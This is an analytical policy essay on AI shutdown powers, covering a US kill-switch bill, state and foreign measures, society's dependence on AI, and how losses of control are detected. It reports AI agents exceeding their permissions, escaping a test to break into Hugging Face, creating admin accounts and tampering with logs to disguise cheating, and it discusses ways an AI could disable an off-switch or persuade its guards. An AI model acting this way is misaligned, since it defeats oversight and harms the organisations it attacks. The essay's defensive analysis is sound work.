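Read literally, the revenue test could exclude a company's newest model, because a model released in March earned nothing the year before. The Secretary of Homeland Security could close this gap, since the bill requires the Secretary to update both definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that.

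Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from answering requests, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. The Secretary would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the system, reducing its computing power, disabling one of its capabilities or moving customers to a backup or an earlier version. These could help because a company that can only shut everything down may wait too long to do it.

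Four kinds of event count as a "covered incident":

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut a system down,
- unintended conduct by a system that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage,
- a system's concealment of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

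The bill requires a minimum amount of harm only for unintended conduct. It also defines loss of control far more broadly than the *International AI Safety Report 2026* does, because it includes cases in which people could easily regain control. The agent that went to the coin's old place would fit the bill's definition if it were a large commercial system. This breadth lets officials act before anyone dies, but it leaves a great deal to their judgement.

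A company would have to report an incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. If the Secretary determined that an incident had occurred, the Secretary could order a proportionate response after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would have to carry out the order as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users where it could, and confirm that it had complied. Officials would then verify compliance through audits, inspections or operating data. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* points out that the government would have neither its own switch nor direct access to the company's servers.

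The company has 48 hours to petition the Secretary to reconsider, but the petition does not suspend the order. If the Secretary does not decide within five days, the petition counts as denied. The company can also ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review the order within 60 days of receiving the order. The bill sets no expiry date for orders.

### A hypothetical incident

Suppose a developer earns $10 billion a year from a model that took $300 million of computing power to develop. An electricity company uses agents based on this model to schedule repairs. To finish a job faster, one agent removes a limit on which control systems it may use, then deletes the record of the change. This is a covered incident even though nobody is hurt, because the agent altered a safety restriction without permission and hid an action from monitoring.

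| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The developer discovers what the agent did |
| 3 | The electricity company tells the Department of Homeland Security |
| 4 | The Secretary orders the developer to block the agents from control systems and move electricity companies to an earlier version of the model |
| 6 | Last day for the developer to petition the Secretary |
| 11 | Last day for the Secretary to answer a petition from day 6 |
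| 15 | Last day for the developer to report the incident |
| 64 | Last day for the developer to go to court |

The Secretary can act on day 4 only because the electricity company alerted the government. Otherwise, the government might have heard nothing until day 15, and the agents could have kept working in the meantime. A 15-day reporting deadline is too long for a system that takes several actions a second.

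The order in the example doesn't affect the developer's other customers. If the Secretary had stopped the whole model by mistake, the developer might have waited a week for the same Secretary to answer its petition and lost about $190 million in sales.

### Whether the fines are large enough

A company that broke the rules would face a fine of up to $2 million a day, or up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. How much the larger fine would deter a company depends on what it earns from the system.

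| Yearly revenue from the system | Revenue per day | $20 million as a share of daily revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $1.4 million | 1,460% |
| $7.3 billion | $20 million | 100% |
| $10 billion | $27 million | 73% |
| $40 billion | $110 million | 18% |

A developer with $40 billion in annual revenue could defy the order, pay the full fine and still have about $90 million a day left before running costs. The fine might exceed its profit, however, if running the system cost more than 82% of that revenue. The penalty would ruin the smallest companies the bill covers, but the largest, which probably run the most capable systems, might treat it as a cost of business.

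Besides fining a company, the Secretary can refer a case to the Attorney General, who can ask a federal court to order compliance, and executives are much less likely to defy a judge. Going to court takes time, and the department must give notice and an opportunity for a hearing before it can impose the fine. A daily fine equal to the system's daily revenue would remove the gain from defiance for companies of every size.

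### Tests, unreleased models and published weights

Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The bill may not cover that incident, because it applies only to events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI said the break-in occurred during an internal evaluation. Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave to find its faults.

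The exclusion has a good reason behind it, because developers routinely provoke bad behaviour in tests and would have a reason to test less if every instance were a covered incident. A court might decide that an agent attacking another company is no longer in a test, since the bill defines red-teaming as happening in a controlled environment. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so a developer could argue that the exclusion still applied. Congress could settle this by ending the exclusion as soon as a system affects a computer or a person outside the test.

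The bill may also not cover unreleased models, such as the one used by the agent that broke into Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast reads the bill as covering only systems that companies offer to third parties. However, once a company qualifies because of a product already on sale, its duty to maintain an off-switch might extend to its other large systems. But a developer that used its best model only for its own research, and sold nothing, would clearly fall outside the bill, even though that model could still escape.

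If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough computers can run a copy. The developer can close its own online service, but it cannot recall the copies. The bill would apply to a company hosting one of these copies only if that company earned $500 million a year from it, so smaller hosts would be exempt, however many there were. The Secretary must consider how developers make weights available when updating the definitions, but changing a definition cannot give a developer control over other people's computers. Developers cannot recall stolen weights either. People would have to find those copies and cut them off from computers, networks or power, which is a matter of containment.

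### Who suspended Claude Fable 5

The American government has already forced a company to take AI models offline. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive that led to the suspension of Anthropic's two most powerful models, as Lieu recounts in an article arguing for his bill. The government had concluded that the models' guardrails could not prevent catastrophic cybersecurity incidents. A press release from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), identifies the models as Mythos 5 and Fable 5 and refers to their advanced hacking abilities.

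By this account, the government decided on the suspension because of what people might do with the models; neither model had escaped. Export controls restrict who may receive a technology, so they are an indirect way to stop a service. Lieu complains that officials had to improvise because they had no defined level of risk at which to act and no options between doing nothing and a shutdown "felt around the world". He had a bill to promote, but his criticism is reasonable, because export law was not designed for AI emergencies.

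The Secretary could issue an emergency order only after a covered incident. Weak guardrails are not one, so this power would not cover the problem with Anthropic's models, although the press release presents the bill as a remedy for both that problem and the Hugging Face break-in. If a similar problem arose after the bill became law, the government might have to use export controls again. To cover such cases, Congress would have to allow an order before an incident, on evidence of a serious and imminent danger.

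### California

In 2024, California came close to requiring developers of large AI models to be able to shut them down. Its legislature passed SB 1047, which applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, or more than $10 million to adapt from an existing large model. Developers would have needed the ability to carry out a full shutdown promptly before they began training. The requirement would therefore have covered unreleased models, but it applied only to copies under the developer's control.

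Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. According to the R Street Institute, he wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science" and objected to applying strict standards to even a system's most basic functions, regardless of how the system was used. That objection is fair for many safety rules but weaker for an off-switch, because a developer needs one whatever its customers do with the model.

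Newsom returned to the idea after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from tests and attacked other organisations. On 18 September 2026 he ordered state agencies to recommend changes to the law by 16 November. The order did not require companies to install anything (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*). California already had SB 53, a 2025 law that requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), that law sets a high threshold for reporting, and Newsom wanted the reporting requirement to cover a range of loss-of-control incidents.

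The agencies' recommendations go further than H.R. 9917. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that officials could stop a model without waiting for an incident if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. The order would take effect at once, but a developer could ask a court to suspend it temporarily. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and withdraw the order once the danger had passed. California's emergency services office would then investigate what had happened.

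CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that developers would have to show they could shut down their models, and to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. In the electricity example, the report would be due on day 2, before the Secretary's order, instead of eleven days after it. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that independent testing would continue throughout training, development and deployment, which should help with unreleased models.

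None of this is law yet. Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* reports that Newsom's administration has drafted legislation and that he wants it passed before he leaves office. Legislators return on 7 December.

Congress could also override part of it. The FRONTIER Act, another federal bill, would in its original form stop states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. That might leave California with the power to shut models down but without the reports it needs to decide when to use that power. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the bill's Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, is rewriting it to override only weaker state laws. Her Republican co-author has not agreed to the changes.

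### The European Union and the United Kingdom

Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, the European Commission can require the developer of a general-purpose model to reduce a serious systemic risk, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The act set 2 August 2026 as the date when the Commission could start enforcing these rules with fines. A developer that fails to comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of $40 billion, the maximum is $1.2 billion, equal to 60 days of the highest daily fine under H.R. 9917.

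This power to regulate a product is less suited to an emergency that lasts a few hours. Article 93 has no equivalent of the American bill's 48-hour procedure, and the Commission may begin with a structured dialogue with the developer. The power also applies to the European market, so a developer could withdraw a model there and keep running it elsewhere. The act generally excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market, which leaves much the same gap as in H.R. 9917.

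The British government has so far relied on advice and testing. In October 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, said companies should not release a system if they could not adequately control its risks. TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister* reports that he expects new AI rules in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, focused on reporting and disclosing incidents. The measures he named did not include a power to order a shutdown, though a security executive quoted in the article hoped Parliament would consider one.

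Such a power would be of limited use to Britain acting alone, since American companies own most of the leading models. A British order could cut off service to British customers, but it could not stop the model from running on American computers. In September, President Trump asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their latest models with British testers until American laboratories had examined them, and Britain had to negotiate with the White House to keep its access.

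| Measure | What it provides | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9917 (US) | A duty to maintain an off-switch, and federal orders after an incident | In committee |
| SB 1047 (California) | A duty to be able to carry out a full shutdown | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| November recommendations (California) | State orders when a catastrophe is imminent | Newsom has drafted legislation |
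| Article 93 of the AI Act (EU) | Orders to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | In force |
| NCSC advice (UK) | Guidance for operators on halting their own agents | Not binding |

### Misuse of the switch

A government could use a shutdown power to punish a company that had offended it, or to shut down a service just before an election because its opponents relied on it. The broad definition of loss of control in H.R. 9917 makes such abuse easier. Almost any large system will sometimes pursue a goal that its developer did not intend, so an official looking for a pretext to shut one down could probably find one.

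Under the bill, orders must be proportionate, the Secretary must explain them to Congress, and a court can review them. But the company's first appeal goes to the Secretary, and orders do not expire automatically. California's proposal is better because it requires officials to lift an order when the danger ends. A stronger safeguard would make every order expire after a week unless a judge had seen the evidence and extended it. Officials could still act within minutes, but they could not keep a lawful service closed for months on their own authority.

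### Attacks on the switch

Hackers or a hostile state might use a shutdown mechanism to disable services that people need. A single switch that controlled every model would be a very attractive target. H.R. 9917 avoids this by leaving each company to carry out the orders it receives, so an attacker would have to break into the companies one at a time or forge an order from the Secretary. Companies could guard against forgery by confirming each order through a second channel, which should take only a few minutes.

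A rogue AI would want to stop the switch from working, and so might a thief using a stolen account. Developers therefore need at least one way to cut off a model without relying on any computer the model can reach, such as having staff who can disconnect the machines by hand. This adds some risk of sabotage by employees, which developers can reduce by requiring two people to act together.

### Disruption and delay

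Shutting down a widely used model could interrupt hospitals, payments or power supplies, and the harm would grow as society came to depend more on AI. This risk is the best argument for having measures milder than a shutdown ready. H.R. 9917 requires the Secretary to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the rules.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that a system will cause $100 billion of damage within a day. Shutting it down would prevent $1 billion of expected damage but cost its users $500 million. Disabling one capability would remove 80% of the risk and cost $50 million. The milder measure is better, with a net benefit of $750 million compared with $500 million for the shutdown. If the chance of disaster were 10%, the shutdown would be better, at $9.5 billion compared with $7.95 billion. With these figures, officials should shut the system down once the chance of disaster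 exceeds 2.25%.

Opponents of regulation also fear that it would slow American developers and help China. Mark Beall, president of The AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, replies that companies able to monitor and stop their agents will release them sooner and win customers in riskier markets. He may be right about banks and hospitals, which have reason to demand such control. But a law would hardly be necessary if customers reliably paid for that control, and they may not care about harm to other people.

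Milder measures also depend on knowing which part of a system is dangerous. Disabling the agent's access to control systems would have ended the incident at the electricity company, but it would do little against a system that had hidden a second way in. Officials who suspected this would have to accept the consequences of a full shutdown.

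## Keeping society able to live without the systems it may have to switch off

An off-switch protects people only if they can live without the systems it shuts down. The computer security researcher Nicolas Papernot explains in NDTV's *Can We Shut Down AI?* that as institutions and businesses automate more of daily life with AI, cutting off its computing power will also stop the legitimate work it does. He expects the costs to be "enormous".

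The blackout of 28 April 2025 gives some idea of how disruptive switching off AI systems could be. Nearly all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power around midday, and the grid operators needed until the next morning to restore most of it. Trains stopped, and many shops could take only cash. Spain's main employers' organisation estimated the cost to the country at about €1.6 billion, or 0.1% of a year's output. AI did not cause the blackout, and losing electricity is worse than losing AI would be today, but the difference will shrink as more services come to depend on both.

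Suppose officials fear that a system will do €200 billion of damage, and that switching it off would prevent all of it. If a one-day shutdown cost as much as the Spanish blackout, about €1.6 billion, it would be worthwhile once the chance of disaster exceeded 0.8%. A two-week shutdown at the same daily cost would come to about €22 billion, so the chance would have to exceed 11%. If society relied on the system so heavily that a shutdown would also do €200 billion of damage, officials would have to be certain of the disaster before they acted. Growing dependence therefore makes officials wait for stronger evidence, which gives a rogue AI more time. The AI would not need to disable its off-switch if a shutdown were too damaging for officials to order.

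### How people could lose influence without a conflict

In 2025 Kulveit and colleagues argued that humans could be permanently disempowered even if no AI system ever rebelled, a process they called gradual disempowerment. They argued that the economy, culture and the state serve people partly because they need people, and that AI could remove that need. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises and criticises their argument.

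Firms pay wages because they need workers. Workers spend those wages, which gives other firms a reason to make what workers want. If AI did the work more cheaply, people would lose this income. If AI also decided what to buy and build, people would lose much of their influence over what the economy produces.

Culture has also depended on human work. Until now, a set of ideas that killed its followers or left them unable to work could not spread very far. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay that disputes much of the disempowerment argument, accepts that this limit would disappear once machines did the work. AI systems might also produce most of what people read and watch, and could exploit people's psychological weaknesses.

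A state needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gives them some power over it. If a government gets 60% of its revenue from taxing workers and half of them strike, it loses 30% of its revenue and will probably negotiate. If workers supplied only 10%, the same strike would cost it 5%, and it could wait for the strikers to run out of money. A reader commenting on *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches* compares this with countries whose rulers live off gold mines near a port and have little need to fund schools or hospitals. Another commenter asks why modern economies then support so many people who do no work. This may be partly because those people have votes and working relatives, but it is unclear how much that would protect them if hardly anyone worked.

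These losses could reinforce one another. Wealth buys political influence and shapes culture, and in a culture that admires AI, people more easily hand it further decisions. A firm or state that kept people in charge might fall behind its competitors. Switching off one system would not reverse the process, because another would take over its work.

### Whether people would notice and resist

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people could lose their wages and still keep their wealth. AI systems own nothing by default, so if they did all the work, all the income would go to the humans who owned the companies and machines. If AI systems earned wages, governments could tax away more than half. Most people might still lose their economic power, but the owners would not. The essay therefore considers extreme concentration of power among humans much more likely than the disempowerment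 of everyone. It guesses that, in a world where developers had solved the technical problem of alignment, the disempowerment of everyone is a tenth as likely as either that concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

Defenders of the argument, including some of the people who made it, reply that property is only as secure as the state that enforces it. A worker can earn more to replace lost savings, but a pensioner who loses his pension may starve. People can also own an income in name only. Britain's tax authority collects revenue in the King's name, but he has almost no say in how the government spends it. The comparison is imperfect because English kings did not give up their power peacefully. One was executed and another deposed, so people who saw themselves losing power might also fight to keep it.

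Another question in the essay is how a few dozen heads of government and AI companies could lose control without noticing, given that they would have truthful AI advisers and strong reasons to cooperate. The defenders answer that heads of large institutions often serve them more than they direct them. Some leaders might knowingly accept a bargain that kept them rich for life and left everything to their AI afterwards. Others might want to cooperate but fail to agree on how to divide the gains. The critics are probably right that a small elite is more likely to keep power than to lose it, but most people would have lost their say in the future either way.

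Jedlička has a different objection, that the gradual scenarios he examines ignore how people interpret events and organise against them. In these scenarios, every feedback makes matters worse, and society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. But people may react even to events they only expect, as when customers who believe a bank will fail all withdraw their money and so cause it to fail. He calls a sudden social break caused by the expectation of very advanced AI a "social singularity". People have often resisted new technologies, which gives his view some support. However, he also lists lock-in among the processes that will matter, and resistance may come only after going back has become very difficult.

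The same difficulty affects the essay's advice to leave most work on the problem until later, when people will understand it better and have powerful AI to help them. Waiting may be sensible for writing tax law, but it is a poor plan for keeping a hospital able to run without AI, because the hospital can't quickly replace the staff who know how once it has lost them. The essay is more convincing when it says that refusing to hand decisions to a well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake. People can accept this and still keep the ability to take the decisions back, in case they have misjudged the AI.

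### How far firms and governments rely on AI

Surveys of AI use give different figures, largely because they ask different people different questions. The U.S. Census Bureau asked firms whether they had used AI "in producing goods and services" in the past two weeks. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* used the answers to put the share at 11% in November 2025, with larger firms weighted more heavily. That figure is a year old and probably too low now. At the time, another survey found that 37% of Americans had used generative AI at work.

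Surveys that ask about AI use more broadly report higher figures. @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026) describes a survey of executives at about 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. On average, 69% of firms used some kind of AI, but the executives themselves used it for only about an hour and a half a week, and more than 90% of the firms reported no effect on employment over the previous three years. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) describes an August 2026 survey by Goldman Sachs of 2,473 graduates of its programme for American small businesses. Of these, 86% used AI, but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations, and full integration is a much better measure of dependence than use.

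The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, came closer to asking about dependence directly. Texas Border Business' *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses* (2026) reports that 66% of the small firms surveyed use AI. Of those that do, 78% said limiting their access would slow their growth, and 75% said it would hurt their profits. A firm can stay open while growing more slowly, so these answers suggest that most small businesses could survive a shutdown today.

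Agents may create deeper dependence than chatbots because they do the work themselves. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) cites a Deloitte survey of companies that already use AI. Almost a quarter used agents at least moderately, and only one in five had a mature way of governing them. Jackson adds that governments, including that of the United States, are rapidly building AI into systems ranging from administration to defence.

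None of these surveys measures indirect dependence. A bakery that uses no AI would answer "no" to every question, but it could still have to close if AI systems were switched off and its card processor, flour supplier or electricity company could not work without them.

### Testing a hospital

Regulators could get a better measure by examining each service separately. They need to know how soon a shutdown would start to do harm, whether the staff could take over, and whether anyone has tried it. Suppose a hospital uses products from several companies that all run on the same AI model, and the model is switched off at nine on a Monday morning.

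| Service | Time until patients suffer | Can staff take over? | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking medicine doses | Hours | Yes, at half the speed | On one ward |
| Picking out urgent scans | Hours | Two senior doctors can | No |
| Reading scans | Days | 250 of the 400 that arrive each day | No |
| Ordering supplies | A week | Yes, by telephone | Yes |
| Billing | Weeks | Yes, slowly | No |

The cheapest way for the hospital to prepare for losing its AI is to train more people to recognise urgent scans. Without AI, its five specialists can each read 50 scans a day, which would leave 150 of each day's 400 unread and 1,050 waiting after a week. Hiring three more specialists would close the gap, but only 80 of each day's scans are urgent, and the present staff could easily read those if somebody picked them out. If nobody did, and the specialists read the scans in order of arrival, an urgent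 scan that came in at the end of the week would wait more than four days.

Chin and colleagues help find such gaps by dividing the work of staying in control into sensing what is happening, deciding what to do, and acting. The hospital's surgeons can still operate without AI, but they may not know which patient needs an operation first. An inspector who asked only whether the staff could still do their jobs would probably miss this.

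A fallback passes the test only if staff have worked a normal shift with the AI off and kept up with the urgent cases. The hospital should first try this on one ward, with the AI ready to be switched back on, and later without warning. It should also check that backup software from a second supplier doesn't depend on the same model, since a legal order to shut that model down would stop both products.

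The result will get worse if nobody repeats the test. PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring* reports a survey in which 26% of small and medium-sized businesses had skipped a hire, ended a contract, cut hours or laid someone off because of AI. Skipped hires were roughly four times as common as layoffs. Skills can therefore disappear without layoffs, as experienced workers retire and nobody learns the job from them.

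### Preparing to manage without AI

Manual operation needs people, instructions and equipment that still work when the AI is off. A water company, for example, needs staff who can open its valves by hand, paper records of where the valves are, and radios that don't depend on the company's network. It can keep its staff in practice by running one part of its system by hand for a day each month, with a different crew each time.

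Backups have to be kept where the AI can't access them. Jackson lists cases in which agents wiped companies' program code, and an agent that can delete the original can often delete a copy on the same network. An organisation should keep one copy offline, under accounts that no agent can use, and regularly rebuild a working system from it. It also needs software that runs without the AI for its most urgent tasks, since restored data is of little use if only the AI can process it.

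Reserves of food, fuel and medicine cover the shortfall until manual work restores normal supply. Suppose AI organises a city's food deliveries, and after a shutdown trained dispatchers manage 40% of the usual amount on the first day and 10 percentage points more each day. Deliveries are back to normal on the seventh day, and the total shortfall equals 2.1 days of normal supply. Without training, deliveries might start at 10% and rise by only 5 points a day. The city would then need a reserve of about 8.6 days, so training can replace a large part of a stockpile.

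Power needs special attention because the other reserves depend on it. During the Spanish blackout, hospitals ran on diesel generators, which work only as long as somebody delivers fuel. Many power stations also need outside electricity to start, so a grid needs some stations that can start without it and engineers who can reconnect the rest in the right order. If AI normally handles the reconnection, the engineers have to practise doing it without AI.

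All this costs money, and a firm that pays to maintain skills it rarely uses may lose customers to one that does not. Jackson argues that resilience can nonetheless be a competitive advantage. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who held that serious accidents are inevitable in complex systems with closely interdependent parts, and expects AI to make such accidents a normal part of life. A country's success would then depend on its gains from AI minus the damage. Suppose two countries each gain 100 a year from advanced AI, but the first loses 40 a year to accidents and the second only 20. If the first starts two years earlier, it is 120 ahead when the second begins, and its lead disappears six years later. This argument works best for frequent, moderate accidents. A firm has little commercial reason to prepare for a shutdown that may never come and would hit its competitors too, so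 governments would probably have to require or pay for that preparation.

### Safeguards that rely on hard limits

Manual skills and reserves help people recover after a system stops working. Infrastructure also needs protection from an AI that attacks it. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater summarise a RAND report that proposes basing this protection on limits that no amount of intelligence could remove. Some calculations take too long for any computer, some encrypted messages give no usable information to anyone without the key, and moving physical objects takes time and energy. They present this as a hypothesis that engineers still have to formalise and test.

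The method comes from ordinary security engineering. Designers start with building blocks based on mathematics or physics, combine them into procedures, and add working practices that people can follow. They also state exactly what they assume the attacker can do. In RAND's example, Alice sends Bob a message that an AI called AIvan tries to read. As AIvan's assumed abilities grow, from finding stored keys to inventing new physics, Alice and Bob move their keys offline, shield their equipment against radio signals, adopt encryption designed to resist quantum computers, and finally use a one-time pad.

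A one-time pad is a list of random digits that only the sender and receiver have. To send 2705 with the pad 9468, Alice adds each pair of digits and keeps only the last digit of each sum, which gives 1163. Bob subtracts the pad to recover the message. An attacker who sees 1163, however intelligent, learns only the message's length, because each possible four-digit message would produce 1163 with exactly one pad, and all pads are equally likely.

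The guarantee holds only if the pad is truly random, stays secret and is never used twice. It also covers only secrecy. If an attacker changed 1163 to 2163 on the way, Bob would read 3705 without noticing. A power station that received its orders this way would need a second one-time code to detect tampering.

An AI might also try to persuade people to give the secret away. Vermeer and Heitzenrater reply that persuasion often fails and that a failed attempt may expose the attacker. They suggest requiring several people to approve an action or splitting a secret between them. If an AI had a 10% chance of persuading each of three guards, and their decisions were independent, it would persuade all three only 0.1% of the time. But guards often trust the same people. If a forged order from their director also had a 5% chance of fooling all three at once, the risk would rise to about 5.1%. The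 guards should therefore report to different organisations and check orders separately.

### Too many targets

Critics object that human attackers have already defeated several of these safeguards. The Stuxnet worm damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges even though their control systems were not connected to the internet. Critics also note that there are many possible targets, including power stations, chemical plants, water supplies and self-driving cars. Protecting them all could take years, and a much more capable AI might arrive sooner.

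Suppose a country has 10,000 vulnerable sites, and an AI attacks each of them with a 0.1% chance of success. The AI would break into about ten of them on average, and the chance that every site holds is less than 0.01%. A country that needed every site to hold would almost certainly fail, even with each one this well guarded. With only 20 sites, the chance that all of them hold is 98%.

The proposal is therefore most useful for a short list of sites whose loss would be hardest to survive or repair. The list might include nuclear weapons, laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens, the power stations that restart the grid, and the channels through which officials order a shutdown. For everything else, the aim would be to keep damage at one site from spreading and to repair it quickly. Vermeer and Heitzenrater want each layer of defence to slow the attacker and make detection more likely, so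 that people can respond, for instance by containing the AI, but they do not promise perfect protection. These layers would also help against human attackers and against copies of a model that its developer can't recall.

The list would not stop an AI that invented a weapon needing none of these sites, or one that people had already let in. If an electricity company allows an AI to run its control room, the AI has the codes and the authority to use them, and encryption protects its orders just as it would an engineer's. The company's engineers then need a way to take back the controls and enough practice to run the grid themselves.

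## Noticing a loss of control and finding its source

People can take back the controls of a power station, or switch off a dangerous system, only if they know something is wrong. They have to detect unusual activity, establish that an AI system is causing it, find out whose system it is, and alert somebody who can stop it. Gruetzemacher treats detecting and confirming an incident as steps that come before any response, and considers both very challenging. He adds that some losses of control could happen faster than people can make decisions.

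Different organisations usually hold the evidence for each step.

| Step | Useful evidence | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Detect unusual activity | Records of logins, commands and network traffic | The victim, and whoever runs the agents |
| Establish that an AI is acting | The speed and number of actions, and traces of agent software | Mostly the victim |
| Identify whose AI it is | Stolen passwords, accounts and addresses that match a developer's records | The victim and the developer, each with one half |
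| Alert those who can act | The name of someone with authority to stop the system | The developer, or the company whose computers run it |

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date | What happened | Days since the break-in began |
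|---|---|---|
| 11 July | The agents break into Hugging Face's systems | 0 |
| 13 July | The break-in ends | 2 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack by unknown AI agents | 5 |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks whether the attack affected its data | 6 |
| 19 July | A security alert at OpenAI starts an investigation | 8 |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible and tells Hugging Face | 9 |
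| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public | 10 |

OpenAI therefore took nine days from the start of the break-in, and four from the victim's disclosure, to discover its own part in it.

Hugging Face completed the first two steps by itself. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), software that uses language models to sort security alerts detected the intrusion. The attacker had carried out many thousands of actions from a swarm of short-lived computing environments, which pointed to AI agents. Staff then used other AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, when such work would usually take days. They had first tried leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the attack data because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to a model it could run on its own computers, and advises other organisations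 to have one ready before an attack.

It could not complete the third step alone. On 16 July it still did not know which model the attacker had used. It wrongly suggested either a commercial model whose safeguards somebody had bypassed or a freely available one without restrictions. Its records showed that an AI was acting, but not whether a person had instructed it to do so.

Comparing OpenAI's records with Hugging Face's revealed the source of the attack. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords and access keys among files its agents had saved in somebody else's online account, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them because of the attack, and its investigators had also found the same online account and the name of an OpenAI server. One match could have been a coincidence, since the agents had found some of these keys on the public internet,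 but three were very hard to explain unless OpenAI's agents were responsible. As Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI learned that it was responsible only because it asked for help with what looked like a separate problem.

Hugging Face ended the intrusion into its systems by closing the weaknesses, cancelling the stolen keys and rebuilding the affected machines, and it did not need to know whose agents they were to do this. But the agents went on attacking OpenAI's internal network until 19 July. OpenAI ended that activity by stopping the tests, removing 22 administrator accounts the agents had created and cutting off their network access. By 23 July it believed it had shut down every version of the research model mainly responsible, but it found another one running and shut it down on 29 July. A developer may therefore need more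 than a week to find everything it has to switch off, even on its own computers.

### Warnings that OpenAI missed

OpenAI had warnings before the alert of 19 July. In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging unauthorised messages and reaching the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in. Staff traced it to agents in a cybersecurity test but decided the test did not need to stop. After another alert on 5 July they made repairs, and the tests resumed two days later. The leaders handling that incident did not know how much the agents had been communicating.

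So OpenAI had detected the activity and knew whose agents were causing it, but the warning did not lead to a decision to stop them. Better detection alone would not have solved this problem, though it might have helped. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, but these were not running on the tests in question. OpenAI estimates that its current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. However, OpenAI has since used lessons from the incident to improve its monitoring for this kind of behaviour, so it might do worse against something new. A system that hid its reasoning would also be harder to catch.

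Agents may also interfere with the evidence. Greenblatt (2026), who investigated the incident for the non-profit Redwood Research, reports that the agents tried to tamper with logs to make their cheating on the test look like genuine work. Axios reports that the agents could read credentials belonging to OpenAI's security monitoring tool. A developer should therefore send copies of its logs to a separate system that no agent can alter, and check that alerts still get through when the main network is compromised.

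Outsiders have seen only part of what happened. Three people spent six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The missed warnings of May and June fell outside that period, so the public account of them comes mainly from OpenAI. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and, ideally, have independent researchers investigate the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

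### False alarms and late alarms

Because the response was late, OpenAI had to rebuild part of its research infrastructure and paused some training, Hugging Face had to replace credentials and repair its systems, and Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena. But stopping work at every odd event would also hurt a developer.

Suppose one test run in 100,000 is dangerous, and a monitor flags 95% of the dangerous runs and 0.1% of the harmless ones. For every 100,000 runs, it will raise about 100 false alarms and usually catch the one dangerous run. If each alarm leads to a half-hour pause that costs $20,000, catching a dangerous run costs about $2.1 million. The pauses are worthwhile if that run would otherwise have done $50 million of damage. But staff who have just seen 100 harmless alerts will be tempted to ignore the next, so the developer needs a rule for responding to alerts that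 does not depend on how staff feel at the time.

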